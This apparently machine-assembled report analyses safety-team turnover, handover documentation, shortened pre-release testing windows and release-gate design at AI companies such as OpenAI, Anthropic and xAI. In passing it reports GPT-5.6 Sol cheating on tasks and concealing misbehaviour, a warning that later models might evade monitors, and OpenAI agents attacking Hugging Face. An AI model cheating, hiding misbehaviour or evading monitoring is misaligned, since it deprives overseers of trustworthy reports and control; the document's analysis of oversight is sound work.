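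We can't tell from these reports which company has the worst problem, because journalists write much more about researchers who leave with a warning than about those who stay or leave quietly. A company with 200 safety staff would lose 30 a year if 15% left for reasons unrelated to safety, such as better pay or moving nearer their parents. To compare companies, we would need to know how many safety staff each one had, how many left and how long their posts stayed empty.

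People who leave can also use what they know elsewhere. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work, joined Anthropic in August 2024 and then the start-up Thinking Machines, which Lilian Weng, OpenAI's former head of safety, also joined. Their new employers may benefit from their knowledge, so the overall harm to AI safety is smaller than a list of OpenAI's departures suggests. But those employers can't use that knowledge to check OpenAI's next model.

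Disbanding a team doesn't necessarily remove its people from the company. OpenAI moved all seven members of Mission Alignment to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and nobody seems to have lost a job when it reorganised Preparedness. They could still answer questions, but the routine of asking them tends to disappear, along with the shared folder that everybody once kept up to date.

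The OpenAI record therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that responsibility for its most serious safety tests changed hands often enough to make good records very valuable. Those records may not always have been good. An anonymous former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was never really clear what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. This is only one person's experience, but it concerns the information a successor would need first.

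None of this shows that OpenAI released a particular model too early. In April 2025 it launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, the day before news of Candela's move came out. OpenAI said the model wasn't advanced enough to need a card, and nothing in the reports suggests that Candela's move affected that decision. The July 2026 reorganisation evidently didn't stop the company from delaying GPT-6.1 Astra two months later.

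### Knowledge that people can write down

When Avelino and colleagues asked developers what would reduce the impact of losing a main developer, documentation was the most common answer, with 36 mentions. An active community got 15, and automatic tests and readable code got ten each. These are opinions, and the researchers didn't check whether well-documented projects recovered more often.

One project in the survey had just lost its main author, and its developers said it was doing fine. They credited thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to explain the rules to newcomers. It isn't clear how the project would have managed with only the documentation.

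The documentation leaves out tacit knowledge, which is what people can do but can't fully put into words, such as keeping a bicycle upright. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser and found none that had succeeded using written information alone, even though the published descriptions looked complete. The scientists who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

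AI safety tests probably depend on both kinds of knowledge. The table gives examples for the four subjects a successor would most need to know about.

| Subject | What a tester can write down | What she may be unable to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | The model version, instructions, tools and scoring rules | When an odd score means that the test is broken |
| Past failures | Faults that the tests missed, and false alarms | Where the next fault is likely to be |
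| Exceptions | Who allowed the company to skip a test, why and until when | How close the decision was |
| Unresolved concerns | The evidence, and who has to respond to it | How worried to be |

The items in the first two rows are relatively safe even in a company with poor habits, because a test usually leaves behind code and results. The reasons for exceptions are much easier to lose. Suppose a company skips a chemical test for one model because it closely resembles the previous one. A year later, the manager who allowed this has left, and the company has skipped the test for three models in a row. The new manager assumes this is established practice, unaware that it began as a one-off exception.

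Concerns are the most easily lost, because a person who leaves often takes them with her. Leike, Brundage, Robinson and the three dismissed researchers all made some of theirs public, through posts, an article and a letter. Outsiders can read these, but they are poorly suited to telling a successor what to check. They also have to leave out confidential details, which may be the ones that matter.

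#### How much should a team write?

Documentation takes time away from testing. Suppose a tester has a 20% chance of leaving this year, and her replacement would need 12 weeks to learn the job without notes but five weeks with good ones. The notes would save seven weeks, or 280 hours, if she leaves, so the expected saving is 56 hours. If she spends one hour a week writing them, that takes about 50 hours a year, slightly less than the expected saving. At three hours a week, it takes about 150 hours, far more than the notes are expected to save.

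The calculation treats every hour as equally valuable, but an hour in the last month before a launch is worth much more. Suppose the tester leaves eight weeks before the launch and the test takes four weeks. A replacement without notes would still be learning the job on launch day. One with notes who needs five weeks to learn the job would finish the test a week late. One who had notes and a few days with the departing tester might need only two weeks to learn it, and would finish with two weeks to spare.

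It is probably best to write short notes regularly about the things that would be hardest to rediscover. In Repenning and Sterman's case studies, workers under pressure were quick to skip documentation, so teams that plan to write it all before a launch will tend to put it off. An AI tool could reduce the work by drafting notes from old messages and test results, but it can't recover doubts that nobody wrote down.

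### What the law makes companies record

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes some documentation a legal duty for large AI developers. They must publish a safety framework and, if they make a material change to it, publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must publish a report with a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also give the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

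Developers can remove trade secrets and dangerous details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. The law also protects employees who assess serious risks if they report certain dangers, and large developers must have an anonymous channel for such reports. These rules could preserve concerns that would otherwise be lost when an employee leaves.

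The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models promise to send the EU's AI Office a report before they release one. The report must explain why they consider the risks acceptable, what conditions would make that reasoning invalid, and how they decided to go ahead. The code also asks companies to say who is responsible for managing each kind of serious risk and to give those people enough resources.

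| Document | Main readers | What a successor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The public | Dangerous details, abandoned versions of tests, internal disagreements |
| SB 53 report | The public and the state of California | The methods and raw results behind the summaries |
| EU model report | The AI Office | Practical instructions, and doubts that the company rejected |

The EU report comes closest to what a successor needs, because it records the reasoning as well as the results. If a company writes that a model is safe as long as its users can't retrain it, the next head of safety knows what to watch for. But the company writes the report to persuade a regulator that the risks are acceptable, so it has little reason to dwell on an employee's unconfirmed suspicion.

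System cards have a similar weakness. They are often long and detailed, and an experienced tester could learn a lot from one, but the company publishes them alongside a product it wants people to use. Some of their omissions are sensible, since a full description of a biological test might help somebody build a weapon.

Before these rules, companies could also publish late or not at all. According to Obsolete, OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, and in April 2025 Google still hadn't published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the best model available. SB 53 makes this harder for models above a certain size, but a report published on launch day still comes too late to help a tester who took over the month before.

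### A handover file

A company needs a separate, confidential file for whoever does the work next. For each important test, the file should explain how to run it, which results would be alarming, and what has gone wrong before. It should also name at least one other person who has run the test. The file also needs to list what the company has promised outside testers and regulators, with dates, since new staff are unlikely to guess these promises.

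Every exception should have a reason and an expiry date. Every concern should have an owner who must answer it in writing, and the person who raised it should be able to add that she still disagrees. Then even someone who leaves on bad terms will have left her successor a record of what worried her. The company should keep earlier versions, so that a manager in a hurry can't quietly delete an awkward paragraph.

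Lawyers may object to keeping a list of unresolved concerns because, after an accident, it could show that the company knew about the danger and launched anyway. Staff might respond by writing vague entries or raising their worries only in conversation. A company can't eliminate this serious problem, but it can reduce it by recording how it dealt with each concern, since a list with thoughtful answers looks much better in court than one without any. If the answers would embarrass the company, that may be a good reason to postpone the launch.

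The file would contain some of the most dangerous information in the company, so most employees shouldn't be able to open it. But if only the head of safety can open it, it will be useless once she leaves. Two deputies could have access in advance, with a record of who opens which part and when. A written rule about what they may share with outside testers would also spare them the uncertainty that Korbak and his colleagues describe.

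The easiest way to check a test's documentation is to have a colleague who didn't build the test use it to run the test on an old model. If her score differs from the author's, or she has to ask the author for help more than once, the documentation is incomplete. She should also say how she would handle a few strange results, because tacit knowledge matters most in those cases. If her judgement differs from the author's, they should test the next model together, since longer documentation probably won't help.

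## How far do internal pressures explain short safety tests at AI companies?

OpenAI's staff had about a week for their main tests of GPT-4o in May 2024, and journalists have since described similarly hurried testing of later models. Competition is the best-supported explanation in several of these cases. An internal cause is the leading explanation in only one, OpenAI's o1, and that account depends on a single anonymous source.

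### GPT-4o's week of testing

According to a Washington Post story that the Sun Journal republished, testers squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week, despite complaints from employees. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites a source who said the evaluations took nine days, with staff working more than 20 hours a day. The two accounts may count the days differently.

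OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before this testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post. But the party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI would have had a version to launch whatever the tests found. In April a member of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, had realised that time would be tight. He agreed with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

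The team also rehearsed the tests in advance and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a company insists on a fixed date, this kind of fallback is a sensible precaution because it makes bad news much easier to act on. It can't help with problems found only after the launch.

OpenAI may have released GPT-4o too early. Kahn and colleagues' source said that OpenAI hadn't completely finished or verified its testing by launch day, and that a researcher later found the model might pose a "high" risk of persuading people to change their beliefs. If the source is right, the release was premature by OpenAI's own standard, because its rules at the time allowed it to deploy only models that it rated "medium" or below. OpenAI replied that the later tests had used a flawed method and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely.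 A member of its Preparedness team admitted to the Washington Post that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again," but he said that a week had been enough to complete the tests.

Safety work on GPT-4o also extended beyond that week. Outside experts began probing early versions in March, about two and a half months before the launch, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. OpenAI says more than 70 outside experts took part. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) therefore probably goes too far in alleging that Altman "compressed months of safety testing into a single week". The complaint also repeats the party quotation from the Post, so it doesn't separately confirm it. Outsiders couldn't check much at the time because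 OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came out almost three months after the launch.

#### Who chose 13 May?

Kahn and colleagues' sources said that OpenAI chose the date largely because of Google. OpenAI knew that Google would present new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May, so it scheduled its own event for the 13th to draw attention away from them. The safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date couldn't change.

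OpenAI denies this and says only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. But the timing supports the sources. If rivals held five big events a year, a company that picked its release date at random from 250 working days would choose the day before one of them only 2% of the time.

Without Google's conference, there would have been no particular reason to launch on 13 May, so the date fails the no-rival test and the pressure was mainly competitive. Competition also explains why the date was so rigid, since launching a week later would have allowed more time for safety testing but would have been too late to upstage Google.

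It is less clear whether OpenAI shortened an existing plan. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in a lawsuit that Altman brought the launch forward to compete with Google and "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times (2025)). The Preparedness team already knew in April that time was short, so if Altman moved the date, he had probably done so by then. The lawsuit also concerns a different danger from the one the hurried week was meant to examine, and another week of tests for biological weapons might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would talk to a suicidal teenager.

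### o1 and the investors

OpenAI launched o1, a model designed for harder reasoning problems, on 12 September 2024. One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said Altman had pushed for its release almost as soon as it was trained, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. The company was losing billions of dollars a year and trying to raise up to $7 billion. Many of the teams under Murati thought o1 wasn't ready, and some employees thought it wasn't safe enough, but OpenAI's leaders overruled them. At the beginning of October, staff were still refining the model's responses, which they would normally finish before launch. METR had six days to test o1-preview, the version OpenAI released, according to miclchen's list.

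In reply, OpenAI provided a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, members of its board's safety committee. They said the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations" and that the company had delivered o1 safely. They had presumably seen far more of the evidence than an unhappy employee would, but they shared responsibility for overseeing the release.

The result of the no-rival test is mixed here. OpenAI would have needed the money even without competitors. But investors cared about its lead because it had competitors, and without them, a promising model still in testing might have been enough to satisfy investors. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the company had raised $6.6 billion by late October. That order of events is what one would expect if the funding round hurried the launch, but it could also be a coincidence, because OpenAI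 often launches products and often raises money.

Staff losses could have contributed too. Meyer reports that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August, so there were fewer people to test o1 or to object. However, none of the sources attributes the short tests to a shortage of testers. Jan Leike and the other head of the Superalignment team resigned only after GPT-4o launched, so their departures can't explain its short testing. Some people may also have left because testing was rushed, which would make their departures a result of the rush rather than a cause.

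Murati announced her departure less than two weeks after o1 came out. Her spokesperson denied that the rush to release models had anything to do with it. Whatever her reasons, the safety teams lost an executive who had sometimes used her authority to delay a launch. That is key-person risk in the strict sense, but nobody has identified a later release that she would have stopped, and her presence had not been enough to delay GPT-4o.

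### Months become days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. Many other journalists repeated the story, including Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, but they all relied on the Financial Times's reporting. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) says that reporting had eight sources, who were either OpenAI staff or outside testers.

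OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. One person who had worked on it said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. For o3, the model OpenAI was about to launch, some testers expected to have less than a week. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays a remark from one of them that "we had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

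The two-month finding is the most worrying detail, because a one-week test of GPT-4 would presumably have missed those capabilities. But the contrast between six months and a few days exaggerates the change for at least one tester. METR wrote that it had worked on o3 and a smaller model for three weeks, while OpenAI's system card gives 15 days. Both periods are much shorter than six months but much longer than a week. Testers evidently had different amounts of time, and the unhappiest may have been the most willing to speak to a journalist.

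Two further complaints were about which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised to check whether someone could make a model more dangerous by giving it extra training, for instance on biological data, but it had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI also sometimes tested "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model that it later changed. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

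Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient.

The story's sources blamed competition. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals. That explanation is plausible, but testers know much more about how long they had than about why the time was short. The o3 tester gave a slightly different reason, saying the company wanted the model out faster because "there is more demand for it". A company with impatient customers would want to sell sooner even if it had no rivals. Without knowing who chose o3's launch date, and when, we can't say whether the date would have been the same without competition from Google.

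### The outside testers' complaints of July 2026

More than a year later, outside testers made similar complaints. Some told Axios they now got days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often had to share a single connection to it, with a cap on requests, so they couldn't run large tests in the time they had.

The published testing times don't show a steady decline. The table gives some examples from miclchen's list, which includes only models with disclosed testing times.

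| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
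| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew between 2024 and 2025. The two testing windows from 2026 are short, but they involved testers other than METR, so they don't show that anyone's time was cut. None of the eight windows reached the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a safety test that didn't fit into the time before launch. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, received one version of the model 12 days before the launch and another two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model anyway. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic later declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. That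 was a decision about who should have access, so a later launch date might not have changed it.

Some other problems don't come from launch dates either. Suppose a test needs 100,000 requests and the connection allows 1,000 an hour. A tester using it alone could finish in just over four days, but if she shares it equally with three others, she needs almost 17. The company could solve this by providing more computing power, without postponing the launch. Good tests are also getting expensive. One testing company told Axios that to build a harder hacking test, it would need to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

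More testing time might not give a clear result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) unusually full access, including the model's raw reasoning and a version without its usual restrictions. METR tried to estimate the length of software task the model could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. Because the model often cheated, METR got two estimates and trusted neither: about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

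Axios describes the American AI companies as racing to market, so competition is a reasonable guess for the cause of the short testing windows. Lawrence Chan blamed the testers' lack of leverage. Both explanations could be right, since pressure from a rival may set the launch date and testers with little leverage may then lose time when the schedule slips.

### When the boss names the date

A company whose leader likes to announce dates is the best place to look for a purely internal deadline. Elon Musk and his team at xAI launched Grok 4 in a livestream in July 2025 and promised a coding model for August and a "multimodal agent" for September, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The day before the livestream, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI went ahead with the launch, and the presenters didn't mention the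 episode.

xAI also released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, points out. It is tempting to conclude that the company had no time for safety tests. But xAI told the Future of Life Institute that an outside tester had had access for more than five weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). OpenAI's longest window in the same comparison was two to three weeks, and Google DeepMind's was three to five. xAI didn't name its testers, so nobody can easily check this. If it is true, the missing system card reflects a reluctance to publish rather than a shortage of time.

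Fortune (2025) attributes xAI's haste to Musk's wish to catch up with a rival and then overtake him, which would make the pressure competitive. The release months he promised for later products look more like internal deadlines, since he didn't have to promise any. Those products have no public testing plan, so it isn't possible to say whether the promises shortened their testing.

Meta is harder to judge. According to press reports, it had hoped to release Behemoth, the largest version of its Llama 4 model, around its first AI developer conference in April 2025, but postponed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The conference therefore didn't determine the release date. For Llama 4 itself, the Future of Life Institute lists no outside safety testing, so there may have been no test for a launch date to shorten.

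#### Apple's delay of Siri

Apple missed a release date it had advertised widely. In June 2024 it announced a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would draw on a user's messages and emails and act inside other apps. It promoted these features with that autumn's iPhones. In March 2025 it said they would take longer than expected. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, later explained that the first version hadn't been reliable enough. Customers sued over the advertising.

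Apple didn't release the new Siri, even though it had plenty of rivals and had made a public promise. One reason is probably that Apple makes most of its money from devices, which people kept buying with the old Siri. Another is that the fault would have been obvious. A user finds out the same day if Siri reads out the wrong flight time, whereas customers will probably never notice if a company skips a test for biological weapons. The Siri case therefore shows that a leader's promise needn't be binding, but not that companies would break one for the sake of a safety test. OpenAI's postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that they would.

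### The causes compared

| Case | Same date without a rival? | Competition | Money | Leader's promise or event | Staff loss | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | Strong evidence | Little evidence | A party, but Google's event came first | Unlikely; the best-known departures came later | Whether Altman brought the date forward |
| o1 | Possibly | Part of the appeal to investors | Main reported reason, from one source | None reported | Possible | Whether investors had set a deadline |
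| o3 | Unclear | Main reported reason | Customer demand may have mattered | None reported | Possible | Who chose the date |
| Outside tests, 2026 | Unclear | Plausible | Costs limited some tests | None reported | None reported | Why each window was short |
| Grok 4 | Unclear | Main reported reason | None reported | Possible | None reported | How long xAI really tested it |
| Llama 4 | Unclear | Plausible | None reported | An event date for Behemoth, which Meta missed | None reported | Whether outsiders tested it |
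| Siri | Apple missed the date | Strong, but Apple still waited | Device sales made waiting easier | Announced, then missed | None reported | Whether a safety concern would have had the same effect |

The table probably understates internal causes. Journalists like stories about races between companies. Testers who have to work through a weekend can easily blame a rival's launch they saw in the news, but they are less likely to know about a clause in an investor's contract. This is a reason to keep looking, but it would be wrong to treat the missing evidence as support for internal pressure. Based on public information, competition explains more of these short tests than money, promises or departures do.

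### Are short tests good enough?

All this matters less if a week is now long enough to test a model. OpenAI argues in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a few days after the Financial Times story, that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests have to keep up. It therefore uses a growing set of automated tests, along with slower expert studies to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

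For one week to replace GPT-4's six months, testing would have to be about 26 times as fast. That is quite believable for questions that a computer can ask and mark overnight, but much less so for an expert who has to think of a new way to misuse the model. Once somebody has discovered a dangerous ability, testers can easily add an automated check for it and run that check on every later model in minutes. Automation therefore protects best against dangers that testers already know about. Presumably, nobody had known how to look for the capabilities that took two months to emerge in GPT-4.

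The argument from frequent, smaller releases also has a weakness, because small improvements compound. If a company skips the slow expert study whenever a model is no more than 5% better than the one before, then after ten such releases the model could be 63% better than the last one the experts examined. The company could avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one that had the full study. The complaint that OpenAI had done its extra-training tests only on older models suggests that the danger is real.

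Testing checkpoints is easier to defend because it is one of the few ways to give outside testers a month without delaying the launch by a month. The early start on GPT-4o shows that it's practical. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access could also make up for some of the lost time, because testers who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers need fewer samples, but they add that testers usually need more time to use extra access properly. A reasonable compromise would be a long test of a checkpoint, followed by a short repeat on the final model to check for changes.

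There is some good evidence for continuous testing. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's internal monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. It also warned that a later model might have learned to avoid the monitors, and that a traditional test before release can't rule this out, however long it lasts. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies let it assess the risks from AI agents they were using internally. Such an assessment isn't tied to a launch, so a launch date can't easily shorten it, but one that ends in March can't show whether a model trained in May should be released.

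Outside assessors who work inside a company could fill that gap, because they would already know its systems when a new model arrived. OpenAI's arrangement with four organisations is a start, although Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give such assessors the same access as employees.

The companies' defence is convincing for a small update to a model that experts have recently studied in depth. But neither GPT-4o nor o1 was a small update, and a week still looks too short to test a model that can do something new.

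### Evidence that would separate the causes

For GPT-4o, the most useful document would be the launch plan from before OpenAI knew the date of Google's conference. If that plan set the launch for June, Altman gave up several weeks of possible testing to get ahead of Google. If it already set the launch for mid-May, the conference may have determined the exact day without taking much time from testing. For o1, it would help to know when the investors had to commit their money, and whether anyone mentioned that date when the teams asked for a delay.

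In both cases, it would also help to see the original test plan, including the number of days for each test, and to know who shortened it. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over such records, and the Raine and Lines cases both make the hurried release of GPT-4o an issue. But the parties may settle first, or the court could keep the documents sealed.

For future models, outside auditors might keep these records as events happen. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026. An auditor who saw the testing schedule at the start and each time it changed wouldn't have to rely on anyone's memory or motives.

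Even without private documents, outsiders can learn something from how a company responds when a rival unexpectedly postpones its launch. A company that was hurrying only because of that rival can now give its testers the extra time. If it keeps its own date and still cuts the tests short, the race is probably not the reason it kept the date.

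## What makes a release gate hold against a deadline?

A company that keeps its launch date and cuts its tests, even after a rival has slowed down, needs a rule for delaying the launch. A release gate can be that rule, but whether it can stop a launch depends on how the company designs it. TSB had something very like a gate, with signed statements from its executives and a board vote, and it still moved its customers on the weekend its owner had announced.

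### The parts of a gate

The company should write down its conditions for release before anyone knows the test results. Suppose a new model gives dangerous answers in 4% of biological tests and the written limit is 2%. The company then has to improve the model or openly change the rule. Without a written limit, a team days from launch will probably point out that the last model failed 15% of the time and present 4% as a success.

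The testers need a minimum period that starts when they receive the final model. If a plan sets aside June for testing but the model arrives on the 22nd, they have little more than a week.

Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date should make the release decision. In the testing-time model, a decision-maker who stood to lose a bonus and some pride tested for less than half as long as was best for everyone. A chief executive who has announced the date on stage is in much the same position. But someone who is blamed only for accidents might go on testing for a year, so the decision-maker also needs to hear how a delay would hurt the company and its customers, though she shouldn't be penalized for delaying.

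Refusal should be the default. If a report is late or the decider can't make up her mind, the model stays where it is. In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a similar rule for training and testing, under which staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about a model is false (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

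Under OpenAI's release rules, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". This is understandable, since a group that could block a launch by never finishing its review would have a veto nobody gave it. A time limit would solve the problem more safely. If the group hadn't answered after, say, ten working days, the question could go to the board, with the release on hold in the meantime.

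Some launches, such as an urgent fix for a security flaw, deserve an exception. The person who asks for an exception shouldn't be the one who grants it, and the exception should be on record before the launch. Counting exceptions is also worthwhile, since they can turn into established practice.

Whoever decides on a release also needs a deputy with the same power to refuse. OpenAI's rules allow for a stand-in, but the chief executive chooses that person, who may find it hard to refuse a launch the chief executive wants.

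### When the model arrives three weeks late

Suppose a company plans to finish a model on 1 June, test it for four weeks and launch it on 29 June. Training overruns, and the testers receive the final model on 22 June. The table compares the outcomes with and without a four-week minimum for testing, using the same illustrative numbers as the testing-time model.

| | No minimum period | Four-week minimum |
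|---|---|---|
| Testing starts | 22 June | 22 June |
| Launch | 29 June | 20 July |
| Time for testing | One week | Four weeks |
| Chance of releasing a serious defect | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Expected harm plus cost of the delay | 61 | 29 |

The three extra weeks lose 15 units of value and prevent 47 units of expected harm. If the builders finish training late, the minimum testing time also delays the launch instead of taking three weeks from the testers, so the head of product has a good reason to ask in April whether training is on schedule.

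A team under pressure could get around this rule by handing over a "final" model on 1 June and continuing to change it. The period should therefore apply to one exact version, and the company should launch only that version.

Repairs make a release gate harder to hold. Suppose the testers find a fault, and the company produces a corrected model on 13 July. If the four weeks of testing start again, the launch moves to 10 August, and the team may be tempted to leave the next small fault unfixed. If the testers only have to repeat the most important tests for a week, the launch can still go ahead on 20 July. A short repeat makes sense for a small repair but not for substantial new training, and somebody other than the launch team should decide which kind of change was made.

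The right minimum testing time also depends on the model, since a small update needs less than a model with a new ability. And a company may start to treat the minimum as all the time the testers get. The gate therefore still needs its other conditions, to block a model that has spent four weeks with the testers and failed.

A badly designed rule about timing can rush testers. Anthropic's first safety policy required new evaluations every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), the company completed one round three days late because its teams were improving their methods, which led to better evaluations. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The old rule sensibly limited how long the company could go without testing, but it also gave testers a deadline, which a minimum testing period doesn't do.

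### Ways around the gate

An early version of GPT-4 reached users in India through Microsoft's Bing search engine before OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board had reviewed it. A release gate can fail this way even if its reviewers make no bad decisions. Microsoft could release the model to the public itself, so a review at OpenAI could protect those users only if Microsoft waited for it.

A technical lock would be more reliable than an agreement to wait. In 2024 Anthropic planned to require more than one person to authorise access to its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A developer could use the same kind of lock for launches, so that a partner's computers can't run a new model until both the decider and a second person have authorised it.

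At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, witnesses disputed Sam Altman's account of another safety review. A company should be able to establish whether a model went through its gate without relying on witnesses. If reviewers had to enter each decision in a dated record that the board could read, directors wouldn't have to rely on the chief executive, who may want the launch, to tell them what the reviewers decided.

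The trial also produced some of the best evidence that OpenAI's board can slow a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused many other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company hadn't pushed back. The testimony appears in Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's change from a company under non-profit control to a public benefit corporation.

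Kolter was describing his own committee's work at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant, so he had some reason to present its oversight as effective. It would help to know which models the committee delayed, for how long and whether OpenAI had already chosen a launch date, because a company can easily accept a two-day delay to an unannounced model. Still, a committee that approved everything would be unlikely to make two formal requests and many informal ones.

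When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would have formal power to require safeguards and halt a release. When deciding on safety and security, the company's directors must also consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If they follow that rule, a funding round can't be a reason to approve a model early.

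Not For Private Gain gives reasons to doubt that the committee can use these powers well. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. It may therefore depend on the company for the information it uses to judge the company. TSB's directors also had the power to stop their launch, but they didn't know to ask about the data centres. A few full-time experts who reported to the committee could tell its members what to ask.

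A part-time director who earns her living elsewhere can more easily risk annoying the company. Kolter is a professor, and he is the only director of the non-profit overseeing OpenAI who doesn't also sit on the company's board. This makes him valuable, but it also creates key-person risk, because the non-profit would have no such director if he resigned. The agreements required OpenAI to appoint a second one within a year, but it hadn't done so by September 2026.

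### Astra's four weeks

OpenAI's gate had its most public test in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than "High".

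OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI introduced stricter security rules and paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. It also told the US government that the release would be late, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

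On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety, although smaller training runs and product work continued. OpenAI had been under great pressure to act since its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

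OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one test against a well-protected browser, the model had found unknown flaws and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards now reduced the risk enough for a release, and launched Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

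#### Did the gate hold?

There is a good case that the gate held. OpenAI had written the threshold 16 months earlier, and when its own tests suggested that a model might have crossed it, the company announced this the next day. Outsiders could hardly have found this out themselves. The company also acted before it was certain. If the rule had required proof that Astra was dangerous, the work could have continued for another three weeks while the company gathered that proof.

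OpenAI reported that stopping also required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. A company that didn't take its framework seriously would probably have chosen a less disruptive response.

The case is weaker evidence about deadlines because OpenAI hadn't publicly announced a launch date for Astra, so nobody outside the company knows whether the gate had to hold against one. The later postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. The July breach also makes the effect of the written threshold harder to judge. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, quotes a spokesperson who attributed the delay first to the general pause after the breach and then to extra safety work. Without such a public embarrassment, the threshold might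 have delayed Astra for less time.

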